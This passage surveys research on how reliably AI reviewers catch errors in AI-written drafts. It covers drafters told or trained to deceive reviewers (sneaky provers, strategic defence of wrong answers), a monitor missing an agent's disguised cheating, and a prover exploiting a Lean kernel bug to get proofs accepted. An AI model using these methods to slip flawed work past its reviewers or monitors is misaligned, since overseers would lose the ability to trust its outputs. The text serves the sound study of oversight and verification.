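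In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), an average correlation ρ of about 0.39 reduces nine judges to 2.2.

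Using a stronger model may not remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors, even with each vendor's higher-tier model. The cause is unclear, and some of the apparent errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed.

### Do models prefer their own work?

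A model that passes its own bad draft may favour its own writing, or the problem may be too hard for it to judge reliably. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separated the two explanations by examining judges' behaviour on comparable choices that didn't include their own answers. On average, uncertainty about the right verdict accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. After accounting for this uncertainty, half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant, but some bias remained.

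Models may also favour AI writing in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data on AI systems' bias towards AI-written text and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output. If the preference is general, a reviewer from another company would have it too.

Labels can also bias a reviewer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that verdicts shifted when a label attributed a text to the judge itself or to another model. Hiding the drafter's name removes that influence, but not the errors the reviewer and drafter share.

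### Tasks the reviewer cannot solve

A reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing when the problem is too hard for it. *Variation in Verification* found this on hard reasoning questions with three or four possible answers.

Suppose a reviewer flags any draft whose answer differs from its own, and it always picks a wrong answer on questions with three options. It flags every correct draft. A wrong draft has one of the two wrong answers, so it matches the reviewer's about half the time and passes. The detection rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 100%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

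When a reviewer can't solve a problem, it may compare the draft's answer with its own wrong one. If the answer can be any number, two wrong answers will rarely match by chance, so the reviewer flags nearly every flawed draft and every sound one. Its detection rate is close to 100% even though it can't solve the problem, which is another reason to test reviewers on sound drafts. The few drafts it passes contain the same mistake it made, so shared errors matter most in this case.

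A reviewer that follows the argument has a better chance, since it can reject a proof for one false step without knowing how to prove the theorem. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for research problems with no known solution. In early versions, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws. The later system checked proofs in stages. It compared the problem statement word by word with the original, checked that cited theorems existed and were stated correctly, and only then went through the argument step by step.

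With GPT-5.5 as both drafter and reviewer, the later system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. That is impressive for a reviewer no stronger than the drafter and with no reference answers to check against. But the 95% Wilson interval for 17 out of 17 starts at 82%, and the proofs came from at most 18 research projects, so they aren't fully independent. The system also rejected 92% of the candidates, and we can't tell from the number it accepted how many of the rejected proofs were sound.

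## What happens when the draft is written to mislead the reviewer?

Most of the drafters discussed so far were meant to answer correctly. Researchers have also tested drafters instructed to defend a wrong answer, and drafters rewarded in training for wrong answers that the reviewer accepted. A trained drafter gets feedback on thousands of attempts, so its errors shift towards the kinds the reviewer misses. If instructed drafters fail to mislead a reviewer, that is only weak evidence that trained ones would fail too.

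### One explanation, one verdict

Heitkoetter and colleagues tested four models as both deceivers and evaluators, which gave 16 pairs. The models were Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the more capable GPT-3.5. The questions came from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An evaluator first judged whether a proposed answer was correct. It then judged the same answer again, without access to its first verdict, after reading a deceiver's explanation. These explanations defended wrong answers and attacked correct ones.

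The deception rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the evaluator reads the explanation. Heitkoetter and colleagues calculated it separately for right and wrong answers and took the average. Suppose an evaluator initially judges 80 of 100 right answers and 60 of 100 wrong answers correctly. After reading the explanations, it changes its verdict on 60 of the 80 (75%) and 51 of the 60 (85%), so the deception rate is 80%. Answers that it misjudged at first don't count, which helps separate being misled from not knowing. Only the second percentage resembles missing a flawed draft, since the first measures how often a bad argument makes the evaluator reject a right answer.

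GPT-3.5 was the strongest evaluator in the study, but when other models tried to mislead it, its share of correct verdicts fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The fall was steep with every deceiver, including weaker models such as the smallest Llama. More capable evaluators were deceived somewhat less often. For a given deceiver, the correlation between an evaluator's capability and how often it was deceived was about −0.6.

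Stronger deceivers were no more successful than weaker ones. GPT-3.5 was the least successful, partly because it failed to defend the wrong verdict in 15.8% of a labelled sample, versus 4% to 6% for the Llama models. Removing those cases weakened the correlation between a deceiver's capability and its success from −0.87 to −0.46.

The evaluators had to answer in one word, without working through the question, and some barely knew the material. In one set of runs, the smallest Llama accepted 77% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones before it read any explanation, so it was guessing. Its deception rate therefore mostly shows how easily its lucky guesses change. A bare statement that the answer was right or wrong swayed this model more than any explanation. Bare statements swayed GPT-3.5 less, so the content of the explanations probably mattered more for that model.

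Later work also found that reviewers can be misled, but rarely compared weak and strong models as systematically. *Algorithmic Oversight for Deceptive Reasoning*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that deliberate errors in mathematics could deceive even strong models of the time, and that better prompts and training improved detection. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated research papers in some adversarial tests.

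### Defending a wrong answer under questioning

A reviewer that can ask questions has a better chance of exposing a bad argument. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes such a review for multiple-choice questions. The drafter supports its answer with three to five claims that the reviewer can check separately. The reviewer accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the least convincing claim, and the drafter replies to each challenge. In most of their tests, a review that reached 12 turns without a verdict ended in rejection. The method assumes that the drafter is defending the answer it considers best, and Sedoc and colleagues warn that a strategic drafter could defeat the method.

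Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) dropped that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the drafts, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, reviewed them. For each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In a second, "strategic" condition, they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. Haiku got no warning in either condition.

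The table compares these results with ordinary runs of the same two models, in which Sonnet tried to answer correctly. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Answer that Sonnet defended | Accepted by Haiku | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong, plain condition | 12 of 198 | 6.1% | 3.5% to 10.3% |
| Deliberately wrong, strategic condition | 18 of 198 | 9.1% | 5.8% to 13.9% |
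| Wrong by mistake | 7 of 47 | 14.9% | 7.4% to 27.7% |
| Right | 101 of 151 | 66.9% | 59.0% to 73.9% |

The difference between the two deceptive conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). That p-value fits only one split of the accepted answers, in which Haiku accepted a wrong answer to 9 questions only in the plain condition, 15 only in the strategic condition, and 3 in both. At least one of the two attempts therefore succeeded on 27 questions (13.6%). A drafter that can try again after a rejection would get more wrong answers accepted than either condition's rate suggests.

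Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but question difficulty is also a plausible explanation. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions it found hard, and Haiku probably found many of them hard too. The deliberately wrong answers covered all 198 questions, including ones Haiku could have solved by itself. Comparing both kinds of answer on the same 47 questions would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of deception.

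The 91% to 94% rejection rate for deceptive answers looks less impressive because a third of the right answers were not accepted unchanged either, so part of Haiku's resistance is strictness. The rejections also include four runs in which Sonnet's replies were unusable.

The same pair did much worse on multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, even though Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%). The stress tests didn't include these questions. A reviewer that can't tell right answers from honest mistakes is unlikely to do better against a drafter trying to mislead it, so the GPQA result probably doesn't hold for questions beyond the reviewer's knowledge.

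### Rewarding the drafter for being believed

In both experiments above, the researchers only gave the drafter instructions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained the drafter against its reviewer to make a large model's solutions easier for people and weaker models to check. The reviewer, a smaller model called the verifier, scored solutions to primary school mathematics problems without seeing a reference answer. One OpenAI model, the prover, tried to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

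Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier in both roles, and its new solutions became part of the verifier's training data for the next round.

Let V(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x. For a right solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂ to the same problem, the verifier's training increases

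log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This rewards the verifier for scoring the right solution well above the wrong one. The prover's reward depends on V′, which is a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions written for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is as follows:

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +V′ | −V′ |
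| Sneaky | −V′ | +V′ |

If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is always −1. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the values of V′ are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The first solution earns 2 if it is wrong, while the second earns −1 if it is right, despite its good score. The last two earn −1 because they are unconvincing.

The game trains a verifier to resist false answers, but not bad reasoning that reaches true ones, because the final answer alone determines whether a solution counts as right. A draft that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s would count as right, so the sneaky prover would gain nothing from writing it, and the verifier would learn to accept it.

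### How the verifier and the errors changed

Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by training new provers to attack the verifier and counting the training steps they needed to succeed. In two of the three attacks, a prover succeeded when at least 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones. In the third, the prover was rewarded only for a high score, and it succeeded when fewer than 20% of its solutions were right.

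Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had about 1% of the prover's training compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. When it had 0.1%, two of the three kept succeeding until the fifth round. These results measure how many steps an attack needs, not the verifier's detection rate. An attack that fails within 8,000 steps might still succeed after 20,000.

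The sneaky solutions also became more subtle. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from a later round calculates how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. Its steps are orderly, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

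GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, so GPT-4 could often still detect a flaw in solutions that fooled a much smaller verifier. This is encouraging for strong reviewers, but the solutions were not written to exploit GPT-4's own weaknesses.

People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence that errors designed to fool a small model also fool people.

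A verifier can also have a high detection rate on deceptive drafts only because it recognises the sneaky prover's style. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, with an AUROC close to 1. By the last round, its AUROC stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing. Researchers can check whether a verifier relies on style by testing it on wrong solutions from a drafter that played no part in its training, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their separately trained attackers.

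None of these experiments directly tests a stronger reviewer, because the verifier was never larger than the prover and was usually far smaller. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a drafter should find it harder to anticipate the mistakes of a much stronger reviewer.

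### Separating the answer from the explanation

The original game made solutions easier to check but less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to answer correctly. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss by first training a solver to answer correctly and then leaving it unchanged. A faithful translator rewrote the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them, keeping the same answers. A sneaky translator, which was given the correct answer, wrote convincing solutions that reached wrong ones.

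The solver and both translators started from a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the faithful translator scored nearly the same, at 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They point out that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may also have lowered its score.

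A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the reward changes sign, so the translator loses points if its version scores above average. This should discourage it from making the solver's mistakes look convincing, which would help any reviewer. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. But the reported results cover only two rounds, and the experiment did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

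### Training against errors that adapt

Other researchers use the same kind of contest mainly to produce better reviewers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) pairs a generator that learns to make subtler errors with a model that learns to catch them. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built both sides from Qwen2.5-7B. Their "sneaky generator" turned a correct step in a mathematics solution into a wrong one, and a critic judged the step. To make sure the change was a real error, they had another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. The altered step counted only if that model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. The generator won if the critic missed the error, and otherwise the critic won.

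After one round of training, the generator beat the original critic 32.5% of the time but the newly trained critic only 13.2% of the time. The second contest was too one-sided to be useful, and adding its data lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using data from the closer contest with the original critic instead raised accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 70.8% before any adversarial training. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong steps, and its errors were natural, so adversarial training also helped the critic with ordinary mistakes.

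Higher accuracy didn't always mean better detection. On DeltaBench, a set of long solutions with labelled errors, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% only because the critic raised fewer false alarms. The share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a similar contest, the Hide and Seek Game. One small model, Qwen3-4B, played both sides. As "Sneaky", it wrote a wrong solution. As "Diagnosis", it compared the solution with the reference answer and wrote a report on the errors. A third, unchanging model then used the report to try to correct the solution.

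The rewards for both roles use the same formula:

R = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

Sneaky is rewarded mainly for getting the answer wrong, and secondarily for making the error hard to diagnose and correct. If its format and length are acceptable, it earns about 0.61 for a wrong solution that the other models diagnose and correct, 0.76 for one they diagnose but can't correct, and 0.99 for one they neither diagnose nor correct. A solution with the right answer earns at most 0.05. Diagnosis is rewarded mainly for correctly judging whether the solution is wrong, and earns more if its report leads to a successful correction.

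Diagnosis can usually tell that a solution is wrong by looking at the reference answer, so Sneaky's most realistic way to raise its reward is to make its errors harder to correct, which takes it from 0.61 to 0.76. The game demands less of a reviewer's ability to notice errors without a reference answer.

Zou and colleagues tested the errors on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, both much larger than Qwen3-4B. On 94 problems, the models failed to correct an average of 56% of the errors from the game, and DeepSeek V3, the best of the five, failed to correct 47%. The average was 39% for errors from a model trained to fool an off-the-shelf scoring model, and 27% for errors from a model rewarded only for being wrong.

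These are failures to correct errors, not failures to detect them, and the correcting model did not see the original question during training. The results still show that a 4-billion-parameter model trained only against a copy of itself can learn to write errors that much larger models have trouble correcting.

Models corrected many more errors when they used reports from the trained Diagnosis role. Averaged over three test sets, GPT-4o corrected 36% of the errors using its own reports and 67% using the trained model's. For DeepSeek V3, the rate rose from 53% to 70%. But the errors came from the same game in which the Diagnosis role was trained, so the gains might be smaller for natural errors or for a deceiver trained differently.

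### How often was the reviewer stronger?

The table shows which side was stronger in each experiment and whether training fitted the drafter to a reviewer.

| Experiment | Drafter | Reviewer | Stronger side | Drafter trained against a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitkoetter and colleagues | Three Llama-2 models, GPT-3.5 | The same four models | Varied | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Drafter | No |
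| Kirchner and colleagues | A GPT-4-family model | Models up to the same size, mostly far smaller | Usually the drafter | Yes |
| Kim and Lee | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | Drafter, by size | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Neither, at the start | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B in training, five models in testing | Neither in training, mostly the reviewer in testing | Yes, but not against the larger models |

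Only two of the six experiments include a reviewer clearly stronger than the drafter. In the first, the strong reviewer was GPT-3.5, which is many generations old. In the second, the larger reviewers, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, are also old, and the drafter never trained against them. None of the six experiments measures how often a current leading model catches errors from a weaker drafter trained to get past it.

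The closest evidence on drafters with fixed instructions comes from Recchia and colleagues, whose drafters argued for assigned answers. In more than 80% of cases, the best reviewer named the error that an expert had identified. The drafters got no feedback from the reviewer.

A large gap in ability may protect a reviewer less once the drafter gets feedback. A weak drafter probably can't predict what a much stronger reviewer will miss, but it could learn from the reviewer's verdicts, provided that it sometimes produces an error the reviewer accepts. The provers that attacked Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers learned similarly, from rewards based on the verifiers' scores, without any explanation of the verifiers' mistakes.

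## What can a detection rate say about deceptive drafts that were never tested?

Without a test of drafters trained to get past a leading reviewer, anyone who quotes a detection rate as evidence about them is using a figure measured on other drafts. Simple arithmetic shows how misleading that can be.

### An average over kinds of draft

An overall detection rate is a weighted average:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

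Each d is the detection rate on one kind of flawed draft, and each w is that kind's share of all flawed drafts.

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of ordinary errors, and one flawed draft in ten is deceptive in a way that nobody has tested. If the reviewer catches none of the deceptive drafts, its overall detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0%, or 85.5%. If it catches all of them, the rate is 95.5%. A rate of 85.5% may therefore look respectable even though the reviewer misses every deceptive draft, the kind that matters most for oversight.

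Out of 1,000 flawed drafts, this reviewer passes 45 of the 900 with ordinary errors and all 100 deceptive ones, so 69% of the flawed drafts it passes are deceptive. Testing it on more ordinary errors would make the 95% detection rate for those errors more precise, but the rate for deceptive drafts could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) rewrote only an AI agent's stated reasoning and measured how often a monitor still detected its cheating. In the 23% of cheating cases that the agent's actions didn't give away, the detection rate fell from about 95% to between 4% and 11%. The rate across all cheating cases fell by only about 25 points.

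### Choosing the draft that passes

A 95% detection rate means that a wrong derivation has a 5% chance of passing. If a drafter writes 20 wrong derivations and each has an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

This calculation assumes that the chance is the same for every derivation. In practice, a reviewer may be reliable on some problems and very unreliable on others. The table shows how often at least one wrong derivation for the same problem would get past each of three reviewers, all of which miss 5% of wrong derivations on average.

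| Wrong derivations tried | 5% chance on every problem | 10% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | Always passes on 5% of problems, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

A test with one draft per problem gives the same result for all three reviewers, so it can't show how well they would withstand repeated attempts.

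The drafter also has to find out which derivation would pass, either by submitting drafts and seeing the verdicts or by predicting the verdicts from what it knows about the reviewer. A drafter that writes 20 derivations and submits one at random still has only a 5% chance of passing. But one that learns from each rejection may do better than 5% on later attempts, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts could exceed 64%.

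Reviewing every draft twice would help if the two verdicts were independent. Each wrong derivation would have a 0.25% chance of passing both reviews, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passed would be only about 5%. But a second review may repeat the first one's mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. When the tests shared a false premise with the wrong programs, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the model chose a wrong program on one benchmark, and helped only modestly on another.

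### A bound that covers every strategy

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer 42 is correct. A detection rate has the same limitation when someone has to decide whether to trust a single draft.

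Soundness is a stronger guarantee. A check has soundness error s if, for every false claim and every strategy the drafter might use,

P(the check accepts the false claim) ≤ s.

The bound holds even if the drafter has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the check works. It comes from random choices that the drafter can't predict, so it doesn't depend on a sample of drafts.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example. A drafter claims that two networks have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The reviewer secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the drafter which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough drafter can always answer correctly. If it is false, the shuffled network could have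 come from either, so the drafter has to guess and will be right half the time. The probability that a false claim passes 23 rounds is 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million. If the drafter made 20 complete attempts, the probability that any of them succeeded would be at most about one in 420,000.

Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the stress tests on Haiku, proved a bound for reviews in which a person does the checking. In their example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between Lee's keynote and Lee's panel, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model replies.

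The evidence score starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest probability that a false claim passes that check. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review. The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q, so its score doesn't grow on average. If δ is 5%, the score must reach 20, and a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average can do that at most 5% of the time. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most 5%.

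The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements and an organiser who does each check correctly at least 90% of the time, q is 1 − 0.9/100, or 0.991, and the score reaches 20 after 332 passed checks. An organiser who made no mistakes could settle the question by checking all 100 requirements once.

Random checks are much more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Suppose a drafter claims that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, gives C. The reviewer can multiply B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times the same column. This avoids working out AB in full. If C is wrong in even one entry, the two results differ at least half the time. A wrong C therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column, assuming the arithmetic is done correctly.

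The bound applies to one fixed claim. A drafter that submits 20 false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, could again get at least one accepted 64% of the time. Limiting the total risk to 5% requires a limit of 0.25% per claim, which for matrices only raises the number of checks from five to nine. An ordinary AI reviewer offers no such guarantee, because nobody knows how much another reading would reduce the risk.

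Strict checks can also reject true claims. Shu and colleagues gave models 100 tasks that each required proving a true claim to a formal checker. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62, including 21 of the 40 that required several rounds. In one set of runs on those 40 tasks, 44% of its failures involved mistakes in using the protocol or tools.

### Why most arguments lack such checks

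The organiser can list everything that would make the schedule invalid, but a reviewer can't list every case that a proof might have overlooked. Checking random steps doesn't solve this, because a step that was left out can't be picked. Even if the error is in a written step, checking one random step out of 200 will land on it only one time in 200, and the reviewer must still recognise it.

A reviewer that searches for errors and finds none has only failed to refute the draft, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out. A passed check puts a bound on the chance that a flawed draft gets through only if the check has been shown to work with a known probability against every strategy, including accurate but confusing answers. Zhang and colleagues note that an average success rate is not evidence of this. Haiku rejected more than 90% of deliberately wrong answers, but those answers covered only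 two strategies, so that result doesn't establish a bound either.

Some tasks also depend on many human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. Earlier work proved that no efficient check with a single drafter can cover all such tasks, because the result may depend on every judgement being right. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that spot-checks can work if the result would stay the same with a small share of the judgements wrong. If that share is ε, the number of human judgements needed in one of their protocols grows with 1/ε, not with the length of the contract. They also cover judgements that follow a particular algebraic pattern. An average rating of a contract's clarity might tolerate a few mistakes, but a proof usually doesn't, since one false step can invalidate it.

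### Formal proof checking

Mathematicians can instead write a proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly, no strategy or number of attempts will get a false formal statement accepted. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians checked it with a program he had built and formally verified.

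The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would probably notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since a drafter can prove it and appear to have solved the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe how an AI system solved an easier version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. They also audited five collections of Lean problems in 13 overlapping versions. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that a machine could certify,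 such as statements with counterexamples.

According to Xena, of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code did, but a reader could easily assume so.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, and that comparison has its own detection rate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels. The model caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

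Comparing statements is usually much less work than checking a whole proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but its final statement takes only a few. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) found that the formal proof does prove the intended theorem, although some intermediate results differ from those in the papers it follows. Other statements are harder to check. The new formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases.

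A formal proof can establish a theorem even when the written draft contains an error. For example, a formal proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 wouldn't justify cancelling the 6s. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof.

The checking program can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers and a command that runs a proof through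 all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof would now have to get past every checker, which is much harder but not impossible.

### Is this too pessimistic?

A weak drafter doesn't need much skill to get an error past a much stronger reviewer if it can try many times. If one in 1,000 of its wrong derivations would pass, 1,000 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. It is unlikely to succeed only if the chance of passing is practically zero or it gets few attempts. Some evidence suggests that weak drafters may be unable to write an error that a much stronger reviewer would accept, since reviewers catch more of weak drafters' mistakes, and GPT-4 could often find flaws that had fooled a much smaller verifier. But a test with a few dozen drafts can't distinguish a chance of zero from one in 1,000.

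A weak drafter can also make an accepted draft less trustworthy. Suppose a reviewer passes every correct draft and 5% of wrong ones. If the drafter is right half the time, about 5% of accepted drafts are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same relationship when models generate their own training data, and warns that taking many samples on hard problems lets more wrong solutions through. Redrafting until the reviewer accepts doesn't help. As Lu and colleagues explain, the chance that the final draft is correct approaches the share of accepted drafts that are correct, which is 17% in this example.

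Another objection is that a model told to deceive may behave differently from one that deceives without being asked. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that made Lean report success without properly checking the proof. Both accounts could be right, because training can reward a model for using a trick even if it never planned to deceive.

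This objection mostly weakens reassuring results. If a drafter told to deceive gets a false proof accepted, the reviewer has a real weakness, whatever the drafter's motive. However, the test doesn't show how often other drafters would exploit that weakness.

A third objection is that an adversary with unlimited attempts makes every reviewer look useless. This is a fair criticism of tests on ordinary AI reviewers, because even a tiny chance of success becomes a near certainty over enough independent attempts. But a correct formal checker would still reject every false statement, and adding rounds to the network check could offset a larger number of attempts.

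For other reviewers, the adversary's resources need a realistic limit, as is common in cryptography. In *How to Avoid Debate*, some guarantees hold against any drafter, while others hold only against drafters with limited computing power. A company could allow three submissions per task and investigate every rejection. In the earlier example with a 5% chance per attempt, the three-submission limit would lower the drafter's chance of success from 64% to 14%.

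A limit on submissions works only if the drafter can't predict the verdicts. When the same model writes and reviews code, as at OpenAI, the drafter might be able to review its own drafts privately and submit only those it expects to pass, so three submissions could be selected from hundreds of attempts.

### What to report with a detection rate

A report on a reviewer should let readers recalculate the overall detection rate for their own mix of drafts and judge whether the test resembles their situation. The table gives examples with invented figures.

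| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Results by kind of draft | Caught 380 of 400 calculation errors, 60 of 100 omitted cases and 50 of 100 right-answer flawed drafts |
| The test adversary's strength | The same model as the usual drafter, first told to defend false claims and then trained on the reviewer's verdicts |
| Number of attempts | At least one wrong derivation passed on 4% of problems after one attempt and 22% after 20 |
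| Access to the reviewer | The drafter saw verdicts but no explanations, and had no copy of the reviewer |
| False alarms | Flagged 40 of 500 sound drafts, with the same prompt and settings |
| Untested kinds | No research-level proofs, and no drafters trained for longer than the one in the test |

The result for repeated attempts should come from running repeated attempts at each problem. Calculating it from the single-attempt rate requires an assumption about whether the attempts are independent, and the three reviewers in the earlier table show how much that assumption can matter.

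Researchers who claim a bound for every strategy should also explain why each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. For a formal proof, they should report the checkers and their versions, who compared the formal statement with the intended claim, and whether anyone checked that the written argument matches the formal one.

An untested kind of draft should have its own line marked "not tested". If readers have reason to think it makes up a tenth of flawed drafts, they can work out that a reviewer that catches 95% of the rest might catch anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5% of all flawed drafts.
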